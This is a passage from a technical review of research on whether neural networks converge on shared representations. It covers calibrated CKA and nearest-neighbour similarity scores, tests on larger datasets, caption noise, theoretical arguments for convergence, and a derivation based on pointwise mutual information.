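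The lattice also led Shi and colleagues to examine the skeleton more closely. Every input's link to its nearest neighbour must be in the skeleton, because it is the shortest link between that input and any other. In the earlier example with six items, three of the five links join nearest neighbours (cat and dog, parrot and canary, hammer and saw), and the other two connect the groups. In the real models, links between nearest neighbours made up about 88% of the links that two skeletons shared. Nearly all pairs also shared more of the other links than chance would produce, but the researchers could not establish that the number of these shared links rises with model size.

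This weakens the case for global convergence made by You and colleagues. A skeleton spans the whole dataset, but most of the agreement between two skeletons is about nearest neighbours, a kind of agreement that earlier work had already found. It also explains why the two measures rank the 204 pairs so similarly.

### Whether calibration can hide a trend

Shi and colleagues also question the opposite conclusion, that global similarity does not grow. Their objection concerns the combination of CKA, calibration and the search for the best pair of layers. For one pair of layers, the average CKA over all shufflings of n inputs is

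√(p_A · p_B) / (n − 1),

where p_A and p_B are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two layers. This number is high if a layer's activations vary about equally in many directions, and close to 1 if they vary mostly in one. With 1,024 inputs and about 200 effective dimensions in each layer, chance alone gives a CKA of about 0.2.

When researchers shuffle the inputs and again keep the best pair of layers, they tend to pick the layers with the most effective dimensions, which are not necessarily the layers where the two models are most alike. The threshold can then rise with model size even if the matching layers don't change.

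Suppose a small model's highest CKA with a vision model is 0.50 and a large model's is 0.56, both in their middle layers. The thresholds, which come from other layers, are 0.30 for the small model and 0.42 for the large one. The calibrated scores are then 0.29 and 0.24, so similarity seems to fall with size. Comparing only the middle layers, with a threshold of 0.20 for both models, would give scores of 0.38 and 0.45, and similarity would seem to rise.

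Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA in four families, averaged over vision models. BLOOMZ is a further-trained version of BLOOM.

| Family | Parameters | Best-layer CKA, raw | Best-layer CKA, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
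| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained in Pythia, where raw CKA rose faster than the threshold, but disappeared or reversed in the families where raw CKA did not. Pythia also covers by far the widest range of sizes, with its largest model about a hundred times the size of its smallest. When the researchers chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that the question of global convergence "remains open".

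Predictions made in advance give the explanation some support. For three of the families, the researchers forecast the thresholds from the features of single models before comparing any of the new models with others. But they wrongly predicted that calibration would weaken the trend in Pythia. They also expected the trend in LLaMA-1 to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best, but it reversed in that case too, to −0.88.

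The two papers also disagree about unbiased CKA. Its chance level is zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should matter little. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in any family, but the retest found a drop from 0.65 to −0.01. Part of the gap may arise because one paper calculates trends within families by size and the other across all pairs by capability. Until someone explains the rest, the result for unbiased CKA is poor evidence for either side.

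Calibration is still necessary because raw CKA rises with width even when networks have nothing in common. The shuffled threshold remains a valid test of whether two models are related at all, but the distance above that threshold causes problems when used to compare models of different sizes.

### Cases where similarity falls with size

The LLaMA-1 result is the clearest fall after calibration, but it comes from only three models. Three sizes can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect trend in a given direction would arise by chance one time in six. Size, depth and width also increase together in these families, so a trend cannot be attributed to any one of them.

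The BLOOMZ models are a more troubling case because the treatment of extreme activations affects the nearest-neighbour score as well. Shi and colleagues compared the models' middle layers with vision models and subtracted the similarity expected by chance. When they cut off extreme activations, as the 2024 experiments did, the correlation between similarity and model size was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours. When they kept those activations and only scaled each representation to the same length, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92.

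Cutting off extreme values is defensible because a few very large coordinates can dominate every distance. But the network computes with those coordinates, so removing them changes what researchers are comparing. The reversal occurs in one family at one depth, so it does not overturn the neighbour trend in the other results. It shows that even the best-supported trend can depend on a step that papers usually describe in their appendices.

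### Which models researchers have tested

The 204 pairs in the two main retests come from only 29 models, so one unusual model can affect a dozen or more results. You et al. allowed for this in their significance tests by shuffling the size labels within each family instead of treating the pairs as independent.

These comparisons also pair a language model with a vision model. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) instead compared language models with one another. They tested 16 models, from older ones such as GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, on sentences from the web. For each pair of models, they used RSA to correlate the distances between all pairs of sentences, and then gave weight only to sentence pairs that were close neighbours in at least one of the two models.

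The correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs and about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods, which contained 0.5% of the sentences. It rose to 0.31 when the neighbourhoods contained 20%. The broad arrangement of sentences is therefore fairly similar in two language models, but the distances among close sentences are much less so. The 0.10 probably understates the local similarity, because choosing pairs that are close in either model includes many that are close in only one, which lowers the correlation.

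Wu and Khosla also chose groups of similar sentences by their content instead of by distance. Among sentences with the same meaning but different wording, the correlation was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 among the varied sentences the groups were built around. Among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content, it was 0.33. Language models can therefore represent fine distinctions in similar ways, but how similar depends on the kind of distinction.

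These results do not necessarily contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis, even though global agreement is higher than local agreement. Wu and Khosla measured how similar the models in a mixed set were, while the hypothesis is about how similarity changes as models become more capable. Global similarity could be high and stay constant while local similarity is low and rises. They do not report whether larger language models are more alike than smaller ones.

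None of these studies includes the largest current systems. The language models in the four-family test have at most 30 billion parameters, and the newest language model in the video comparison by You and colleagues is Gemma 2, a 2024 model with nine billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot easily run these tests on the most capable models, because recording activations requires access to a model's parameters, which the developers of those models do not usually release. Applying the trend to the largest systems therefore means extrapolating, and the next section discusses signs that the trend levels off in newer language models.

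## Whether image and text models agree in detail or only in broad categories

The last section's neighbour scores for image and text models came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. In a set that small, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and they may share little with it beyond a broad category. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to as many as 15 million pictures and found that almost all the agreement on individual neighbours disappeared. They conclude that image and text models arrange the world similarly in broad outline but organise its details differently. Alexei Efros, the Berkeley researcher who objected to the Wikipedia pictures, co-wrote the paper.

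### Why a small test set makes models look alike

Suppose a test set contains captioned photographs of two cars, and everything else in it is a church, a footballer or a map. A vision model will probably place the two car photographs nearest to each other, and a language model will probably do the same with their captions. This counts as a match, although neither model had a close neighbour to choose. In a set with thousands of cars, the vision model may match a photograph to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one that names the same model of car in any pose, so the two choices differ even though both are reasonable.

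The similarity scores fit this explanation. In DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour (1 is the maximum) was 0.80 in the set of 1,024 and 0.91 in a set of one million. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA, the average rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for each model's nearest neighbours in increasingly large sets. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But the score stayed about the same when the number of neighbours grew with the set to always cover the nearest 1%.

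Larger sets lower the score less for some pairs of models. As the set grew, the single-neighbour score stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 models. The image–text score still fell when the researchers chose the best layers again for each set size, used larger models, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions averaging 478 words. Scores also fell when they compared text with video and with sound, in sets of up to 100,000 clips.

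The Aristotelian hypothesis describes the agreement on neighbours as local, but Gröger and colleagues also used neighbourhoods that covered about 1% of the set. On one million pictures, better language models were more similar to DINOv2 when similarity was measured over the nearest 1% of items, but not when it was measured over the nearest ten. The evidence for convergence between image and text models therefore concerns fairly broad neighbourhoods.

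The comparison with pairs of language models is less fair than it looks, because both language models read exactly the same captions. The two DINOv2 models likewise saw identical pictures. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) measured the effect of shared captions on CKA across 120 pairs of language models. The median score was 0.574 when both models read the same caption, 0.193 when they read different captions of the same picture, and 0.865 after correcting for differences between captions. The language models were therefore very similar, but scores based on single captions understated this. An image model and a text model never share an input, so some of their disagreement about close neighbours may also come from the captions.

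### Whether newer language models continue the trend

Koepke and colleagues also returned to the original 1,024 pictures to see whether the 2024 trend had continued. They tested 55 language models, 19 that Huh and colleagues had used and 36 newer ones. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line relating the older models' benchmark scores to their similarity with DINOv2, then used it to predict the newer models' similarity. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and a value below zero is worse than guessing the newer models' average similarity every time.

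| Benchmark | What it tests | R², older models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | common-sense continuations | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues on the two benchmarks closest to what language models train on, but not on the four that test knowledge and reasoning. Even the partial continuation depends on the method of analysis. R² for the newer models was negative on all six benchmarks when the researchers used calibrated RSA or CKA instead of neighbours, and also when they separated models trained only to predict text from those with further training, such as instruction tuning.

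A negative R² shows that the old line no longer fits, which could happen even if similarity were still rising, but more slowly. However, the smoothed curves that Koepke and colleagues fitted to the RSA and CKA scores flatten among the newer models, so similarity has more likely levelled off. Every comparison used one of four sizes of DINOv2 as the vision model, so the language models may have reached the limit of what they can share with that family.

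In a reply published in November 2026, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. On the Wikipedia pictures, the correlation between the language models' MMLU scores and their similarity to DINOv3 was 0.46. On DOCCI, which pairs photographs with long, careful descriptions written by people, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a language model cut the descriptions to about a tenth of their length. ARC scores gave a correlation of 0.73 on DOCCI, while GSM8K scores gave no significant correlation. The quality of the captions therefore affects whether a trend appears, and arithmetic scores are a poor way to detect it.

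The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Herbst and colleagues' 21 models run from BLOOMZ, one of the oldest families in the 2024 experiments, to Qwen3, and a correlation over that wide a range can be high even if the best models have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues asked specifically about models beyond the 2024 range. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their trend concerns the nearest 1% and does not bear on the result for large sets.

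### What the models share on ImageNet

To find out what kind of agreement remains, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They had Google's Gemini model describe each picture at several lengths, from one sentence to more than 1,000 words. They then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models, using the similarity between two good vision models on the same pictures as a ceiling.

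Image–text similarity reached 83% to 92% of the ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA. The scores differ because a few directions of large variation dominate CKA. In one typical pair of models, the three largest directions on each side supplied 80% of the CKA weight. The RSA correlation was 0.75 when the researchers kept only those directions, and adding all the others lowered it to 0.55. Between two vision models, adding the others lowered the correlation by only 0.02. The smaller directions contain more than noise, because each model's own ordering of distances cannot be reproduced without them.

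Koepke and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the models agree on the coarse layout but disagree on the fine structure within it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less clear, because RSA reached 77% to 85% of its ceiling when they compared only pictures of the same class, well above the overall figure. With 1,000 equally represented classes, only about one pair of pictures in a thousand comes from the same class, so the low overall figure must come mostly from pairs in different classes. An example of such a comparison is whether a particular spaniel is closer to a particular lorry than a teapot is to a violin. When the researchers averaged each class into a single point, the correlation rose to 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The models therefore agree fairly well on how whole classes relate, but much less on how individual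 members of different classes do.

The agreement also isn't confined to three directions. Herbst and colleagues compressed the representations of the Wikipedia items and found that about 100 directions were enough to preserve the neighbour score, while much stronger compression destroyed it. That is far fewer than the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, but far more than three. Agreement on neighbours, even within the nearest 1%, evidently depends on more than a few broad contrasts.

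He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, found that agreement between image and text models is somewhat sensitive to finer differences. They fitted a linear map from one model's representations to the other's and scored how well it predicted new items. Turning pictures grey made no significant difference, but removing objects or backgrounds lowered the score. They also tested pairs of pictures generated from the same prompt, in which people had chosen the better one. The preferred pictures scored higher with all the model pairs tested. Both pictures in a pair were attempts at the same scene, so a shared category cannot explain the difference. However, a rejected picture may have left out something the prompt asked for, so this result does not show that the models agree on details such as pose or texture.

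### How much the captions limit similarity

Huh and colleagues had already acknowledged that a picture and a caption carry different information. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no obvious picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument for convergence requires each kind of data to preserve all the information about the underlying events, which neither pictures nor captions do. They therefore suggested a weaker version, in which the information shared by the two inputs and the capacity of each model limit how similar the representations can become. They left open whether this limit matters in practice.

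In a first test, they had a language model summarise very detailed descriptions of photographs at several lengths, then compared representations of these captions with those of the vision models. Longer captions gave higher similarity, as the capped version predicts.

Koepke and colleagues found the same rise, but image–text similarity on ImageNet levelled off at captions of 100 to 250 words, well below the similarity between two vision models. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with new captions, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 as the captions grew longer. The original Wikipedia captions were so short that even language models from different families agreed less about them, with an RSA of 0.75 instead of at least 0.92. The calibrated retests used the original captions, so they probably understate how similar image and text models can be.

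If missing information were the whole problem, Koepke and colleagues argue, more words should have closed the gap. But a long caption is still one writer's selection from a scene, in one writer's words. Several independent captions of the same picture can show how much of a language model's representation belongs to the scene and how much to the wording. Kutlu writes the measured CKA as a product:

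measured CKA = corrected CKA × A_image × A_text.

The corrected CKA compares the average representations that each scene would have over infinitely many observations. Each A is a reliability between 0 and 1, which is low when different captions (or different video frames) of the same scene get very different representations. For the language model Pythia-6.9B and the largest DINOv2 model, on photographs with five human captions each, A_image is 1 because each scene has only one picture, and A_text is 0.606. The measured CKA of 0.407 is the corrected value, 0.672, multiplied by 0.606. Averaging the five captions raised the measured value to 0.618.

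The corrected value almost equals the 0.679 between DINOv2 and the most similar vision model from another family. On video clips, however, the gap remained, at 0.546 against 0.684. The BLOOM model of similar size fell well short in both tests. The correction is also better established for video, where a prediction from two captions closely matched the result of averaging up to 18 others. The corresponding test on photographs missed the precision that Kutlu had set in advance.

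Kutlu's results also cast doubt on the idea of a single within-vision ceiling. DINOv2 had a CKA of only about 0.12 with masked autoencoders, vision models that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, so by this measure two vision models can be less alike than a vision model and a language model. However, Kutlu's main results use CKA, which on ImageNet gave high scores because of a few broad directions. They show that noisy captions hide much of the similarity between image and text models, but not that the hidden similarity is detailed.

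### When one picture has many captions

Outside the test sets, one picture has many possible captions and one caption fits many pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of this using data with up to 12 generated pictures for each text prompt, or 11 generated captions for each photograph. The ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

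This fall is little evidence about the models themselves. Once a prompt has 12 pictures, each picture's nearest neighbours are mostly the other 11. The prompt appears only once on the text side, so its neighbours must come from other scenes, and the two lists cannot match. RSA and CKA scores on the same data barely changed. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the fall as a limitation of the neighbour score, but one that matters for the original evidence, which relied on one caption per picture.

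Averaging several captions of a picture increases the measured agreement between image and text models. He and colleagues found that each added caption improved the linear prediction, up to about ten, and that the gain vanished when they shuffled which captions went with which pictures. In a study of video, *Dynamic Reflections* (2025), going from one caption to ten raised similarity by an estimated 60%. The neighbour score also rose in Kutlu's tests, from 0.118 to 0.211 for Pythia-6.9B, when five captions replaced one. Extra captions therefore lower the score when they are treated as separate items and raise it when they are combined into a better description of one scene. None of these studies averaged independent captions in a set of millions, so it is unknown how much of the fall in large sets averaging would reverse.

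### One reality or separate perceptual worlds

Koepke and colleagues offer the *Umwelt* as an alternative to the image of Plato's cave. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word for an animal's perceptual world. A tick senses differences in temperature and a bat senses echoes, so their worlds may overlap only slightly. On this view, images and text also give rise to two worlds, which share broad categories but differ in how they arrange the rest. Comparing them then means translating between the two, with no reason to expect them to merge.

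Isola told Quanta Magazine that the models are similar because they are "both shadows of the same world", and that similarities explain more than differences do. Efros replied that people visit an art museum instead of just reading the catalogue. These positions are closer than they sound, since two representations can come from the same reality and still keep different parts of it. *Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence but argues that the mathematics behind the hypothesis concerns only relations between data points, and does not justify the Platonic picture built on it.

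If coarse agreement is the first stage of convergence rather than a failure to converge, agreement on close neighbours should start to rise as models improve. So far it has not risen in a test on one million pictures, where better language models were no more similar to DINOv2 in their ten nearest neighbours. The cap that Huh and colleagues proposed could explain a permanent gap, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any remaining difference could be attributed to missing information. For images and text, the evidence supports convergence on broad structure, which may have levelled off, but not convergence to a single shared representation.

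The vision models may be limiting the measured agreement, as a small video model seemed to do in the calibrated retest, but this is untested. Koepke and colleagues paired the largest DINOv2 model with a larger OpenLLaMA model, and the score still fell as the set grew. But two points on the scale are too few to show a trend, and the researchers leave scaling both kinds of model together to future work.

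## Arguments that training pushes networks toward one solution

Whether larger networks will keep becoming more alike depends on what made current ones alike. Huh and colleagues give three arguments that training is the cause, based on the tasks networks are trained on, the size of the networks, and the tendency of training to find simple solutions.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
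| Multitask | Every task rules out some representations. More general models train on more tasks. | General models have fewer representations to choose from. |
| Capacity | Standard training objectives have a best representation. Larger networks can get closer to it. | Larger networks end up with more similar representations. |
| Simplicity | Many representations fit the same data, but training favours simple ones, and more strongly in larger networks. | Larger networks end up in a smaller set of solutions. |

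The arguments apply only to systems trained on many tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share little, because a narrow task can have shortcuts that do not reflect reality in general. A simpler explanation for the similarity is that developers train similar designs on similar data.

### More tasks leave fewer solutions

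The multitask argument restates the contravariance principle. Cao and Yamins (2021) argued in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the harder a goal is, the fewer ways to achieve it, and so the more alike any two successful systems will be. Language models face a hard goal, since predicting the next word of any web page takes grammar, facts and some arithmetic.

The claim that fewer representations can serve a larger set of tasks is almost true by definition. A representation that serves ten tasks also serves any five of them, so adding tasks can only remove candidates. But the argument for convergence also requires the remaining candidates to resemble one another, and this does not follow. For example, infinitely many numbers lie between −10 and 10, and only 2 and −2 have a square of 4, but those two numbers are not close together.

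Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested that step with 5,075 real cities. Park gave small transformers a code for each city and trained them on questions about the cities' positions, such as the distance between two cities or the area of the triangle three cities form. The models never saw the coordinates. Models trained on one task arranged the cities in very different ways, such as in threads for distance and on a curved sheet for angles. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no task in common. The single-task models were also accurate, so better performance does not explain the difference.

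All of Park's tasks were functions of the same coordinates, so a shared solution existed by design. The experiment shows that training on a variety of tasks can lead networks to such a solution, but leaves open whether the tasks implicit in web text and photographs have one.

Tasks also constrain a network's outputs more than its internal representations. A layer can stretch its representation and the next layer can undo the stretching without changing any answer. Training on more tasks doesn't rule out these stretched versions, because they solve every task the original network solves. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks and found that two networks can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, or different functions with similar ones.

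Nonlinear networks have less of this freedom. They typically pass each neuron's value through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Mixing the neurons before this step changes the next layer's input in a way that layer cannot simply undo. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) uses this to prove a version of the contravariance principle. Suppose that a linear map plus a shift converts one network's activations into another's in two adjacent layers. If the task requires at least m neurons in a layer of d, then at least a fraction m/d of that layer's neurons have an exact counterpart in the other network, apart from scale. By a further theorem, if two networks match at the final layer and are minimal, meaning roughly that they contain no redundant neurons, their earlier layers match too, except for rare parameter values.

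The theorems are hard to apply to scaling. Making a network wider raises d, so unless the tasks become harder at the same rate, m/d falls and the guarantee weakens. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to check whether real networks are close enough to minimal. Even networks with matching neurons can get low CKA or RSA scores, because one may contain many copies of a neuron that the other has only once. In transformers, the result about individual neurons applies inside the modules that add to the residual stream, but not to the residual stream itself, which is what most similarity studies record.

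### Whether there is one best representation to find

The capacity argument is that larger networks converge because they can compute more functions. If neither of two small networks can compute the best solution, each learns a different approximation of it. Two larger networks can both compute the best solution, so they will both learn it.

The argument assumes a single best representation, but training objectives score outputs. Versions of the best network with stretched representations but the same outputs would all score equally well, however large the network. By itself, the argument therefore shows at most that large networks approach the same function.

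Networks that receive different kinds of data may not have a common function to approach. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, created pairs of artificial data sources that shared some features but not others. They trained a separate network on each source to predict a label. The label always depended on the same number of features, but they varied how many of these were unique to one source. When the label depended only on shared features, deeper networks became more similar across sources, even if the researchers had heavily transformed one source. As the label depended on more unique features, the highest similarity fell and extra depth stopped raising it, although deeper networks still predicted the label better.

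Real data gave similar results. For pictures of digits paired with recordings of spoken digits, which contain nearly the same information, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was above 0.94. For four video datasets about emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm, where words, faces and voices provide different information, the correlations were mostly weak and often negative. The capacity argument is therefore strongest for networks whose inputs contain the same useful information.

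The order in which networks learn their data can also affect their representations. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights, but one learned 0 to 4 before 5 to 9 and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained identically on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, their accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their average CKA over two layers was 0.86 instead of 1. In five pairs that trained for much longer, it was 0.81, so the difference showed no sign of disappearing. These CKA values are still high, and part of the difference may arise because the networks learned different functions, since they disagreed on about 3% of test images.

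### How simplicity could choose between solutions

A preference for simple solutions could break the ties that tasks and size leave open. Consider a network with one input x, one hidden neuron and two weights, a and b. The hidden activation is ax and the output is abx. If the correct output is x, any weights whose product is 1 will do, including a = b = 1, or a = 10 and b = 0.1. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, adds a cost proportional to

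a² + b².

The sum a² + b² is 2 for the first choice and about 100 for the second, so the penalty fixes the size of the hidden activation and leaves only its sign open. Small random disturbances to the weights have a similar effect, because the average squared error they cause in the output is also proportional to a² + b². Braun and colleagues found that networks robust to such disturbances have much less freedom in their representations than the task alone allows.

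Training can strongly favor one kind of solution in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry their activations forward. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. The networks started from different random weights of different typical sizes, but all 40 learned the same kind of solution, in which the running total corresponds to a position along a line of nearly stable states.

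The researchers then trained more networks with a penalty for resembling the earlier ones. The new networks also solved the task, but with oscillating activity instead of a line of stable states. Across the study's three tasks, such alternatives sometimes did better under difficult or unfamiliar conditions. The first 40 networks were therefore similar largely because of biases in ordinary training, since the task allowed very different solutions.

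Ordinary training does not always lead to a single solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions in networks with identical settings. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss function.

The preference for simplicity must also be stronger in larger networks if it is to explain convergence. Qian and Pehlevan used one network design throughout, so their results do not test whether it is. Which functions count as simple depends on the design, because a function that requires a few small weights in one kind of network may require many large ones in another. Networks of different designs could therefore all have a strong preference for simplicity and still reach different solutions.

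### One picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks with the same output can have different internal representations. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it at every position produces the whole picture. Each neuron's activations over all positions also form a picture, so researchers can view the entire internal representation.

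The first network, which generates a picture of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred network-generated pictures by choosing favourites from sets of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the weights and connections of the chosen networks. The site set no target. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and later a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered one. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random initial weights, to reproduce the picture, and it did so almost perfectly.

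In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull become symmetric only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation, because the network handles one concept, such as the shape of half a face, through several disconnected mechanisms, and mechanisms that should be independent affect each other.

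The trained network might merely be a rotated version of the evolved one, with order that isn't visible in single neurons. To check, the researchers examined the directions in which activations varied most. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how a layer is divided into neurons. The trained network still looked disordered. They found similar contrasts between trained and evolved networks for two other Picbreeder pictures.

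The skull networks show that networks can behave identically but have different internals, but they are weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. Reproducing one picture is a very narrow task, and narrow tasks have many solutions according to the multitask argument. The two networks also came from very different search processes, whereas nearly all large models come from gradient descent, so those models could still converge on a fractured representation.

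Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they leave the experiment to future work. They also note that GPT-3, an early large language model, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 answers both questions correctly, but it could be using either one mechanism for addition or several that now work.

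Park's city experiment shows that training on many tasks does not guarantee a unified representation. Park trained a model on all seven tasks, then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the model learned about these cities through angle questions, it could also use them in the other tasks, but when it learned about them through distance questions, it could use them only for distance. This happened even though the model's representation of the original cities looked like a world map.

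### Shared data and design as a rival explanation

Large models train on overlapping web data with a few standard objectives, and most are transformers. Developers also copy successful designs. These shared choices could make models' representations similar even if many others would work equally well.

Architecture alone can produce high similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems, before and after training. The average CKA between models was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. The mutual nearest-neighbour score also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. Shuffling the inputs does not correct for this, because untrained transformers arrange the same texts in similar ways. Subtracting the architectural effect does not work either, because training replaces much of the initial structure. A high score between two trained language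 models is poor evidence that they have learned the same thing, unless researchers also report the score for untrained ones.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's architectural family predicted similarity better than its developer or data source. However, developers who choose different architectures often choose different data too, so comparing finished models cannot fully separate the effects of architecture and data. Three of the four models studied reliably grouped concepts that people associate, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms with dissimilar wording. This pattern is better explained by models learning which words occur together than by a deeper agreement on meaning.

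Researchers have to train models specifically to separate the effects of model size, length of training and type of image. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) did this with eight versions of DINOv3 in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They compared the models with recordings of human brain activity instead of with each other, which is useful because brains are not transformers and did not learn from web data. They scored each model by the correlation between the recorded brain activity and the activity that a linear map predicted from the model's activations.

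Training had the largest effect. In a model with seven billion parameters, it raised the score from 0.03 to 0.09, and the score reached half its final value about 2% of the way through training. Size had a consistent but small effect. With the same 1.7 billion training images, the score rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. The researchers also trained three models of equal size, each on 10 million images of one type: ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. The score increased with training in all three, but most for ordinary photographs.

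Shared data therefore explains only part of the similarity to brains, since even training on pictures of cells gave the model some similarity to human vision. The small effect of size is some evidence that scale matters in its own right. But all eight models had the same basic architecture and objective, so the study cannot show whether those matter. Growing more similar to brains is also not the same as growing more similar to other networks.

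Researchers could settle the question by training pairs of networks at several sizes. In some pairs, both networks would have the same data, architecture and objective, and in others they would differ in all three. If shared training choices explain the similarity, the matched pairs should remain more alike than the unmatched pairs at every size. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, this gap should shrink as the networks grow, because networks trained differently would approach the same representation. The experiment would require calibrated similarity scores and untrained networks for comparison.

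Comparisons of image and text models are the closest existing substitute. Many of these pairs share neither training data nor objective, and because the two models receive different inputs, a common architecture is unlikely to make them agree on which scenes are alike. Among the models of 2024, neighbour scores between image and text models rose with scale, which is hard to explain only by similarities in how the models were built. But the scores appear to level off in newer language models, which is equally hard to explain if training steadily pushes networks toward one solution.

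## What networks would be converging on

The arguments about tasks, size and simplicity give reasons why networks might converge but don't identify what they would converge on. Researchers have proposed several candidates, mostly by proving what idealised networks must learn. In the most general of these proofs, networks learn similar representations if their training examples link the same things in the world, so similarity depends on the training signal as well as on size. None of the proofs shows that the shared representation describes reality.

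### Inner products that measure co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks are converging on a table of how strongly events are associated with each other. They describe an idealised world as a sequence of discrete events drawn from an unknown probability distribution. A sensor turns each event into an observation, such as a picture or a sentence. The mapping is one-to-one, so the same event always produces the same observation and different events produce different ones.

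A learner receives only the observations, grouped into positive pairs, whose observations come from nearby moments, and negative pairs, whose observations each come from a random moment. The learner assigns a representation to every observation and has to tell the two kinds of pairs apart using only the inner product of the two representations. This is contrastive learning, a common way to train vision models and sentence encoders.

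Let P(a, b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of observations a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be their overall frequencies. A negative pair consists of a and b with probability P(a)P(b). The best guess about whether a pair is positive depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities, so a learner that reaches the optimum has

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where c is the same for all pairs. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often.

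In a hypothetical world, rivers and riverbanks each make up 10% of observations. If the two occurred independently, "river, riverbank" would be 1% of pairs, but it is 4%, so its PMI is log(0.04/0.01) = log 4, or about 1.39. Bank branches also make up 10% of observations, but "river, bank branch" is only 0.2% of pairs, so its PMI is log 0.2, or about −1.61. After training, the inner product of the representations of river and riverbank is about 3.0 higher than that of river and bank branch, whatever the value of c.

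If events correspond one-to-one with pictures and with sentences, then matching pairs of events, pictures and sentences all occur equally often. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is therefore the same in every modality. An image model and a text model that both reach the optimum have the same inner products up to a constant, so after centring, their representations differ only by a rotation.

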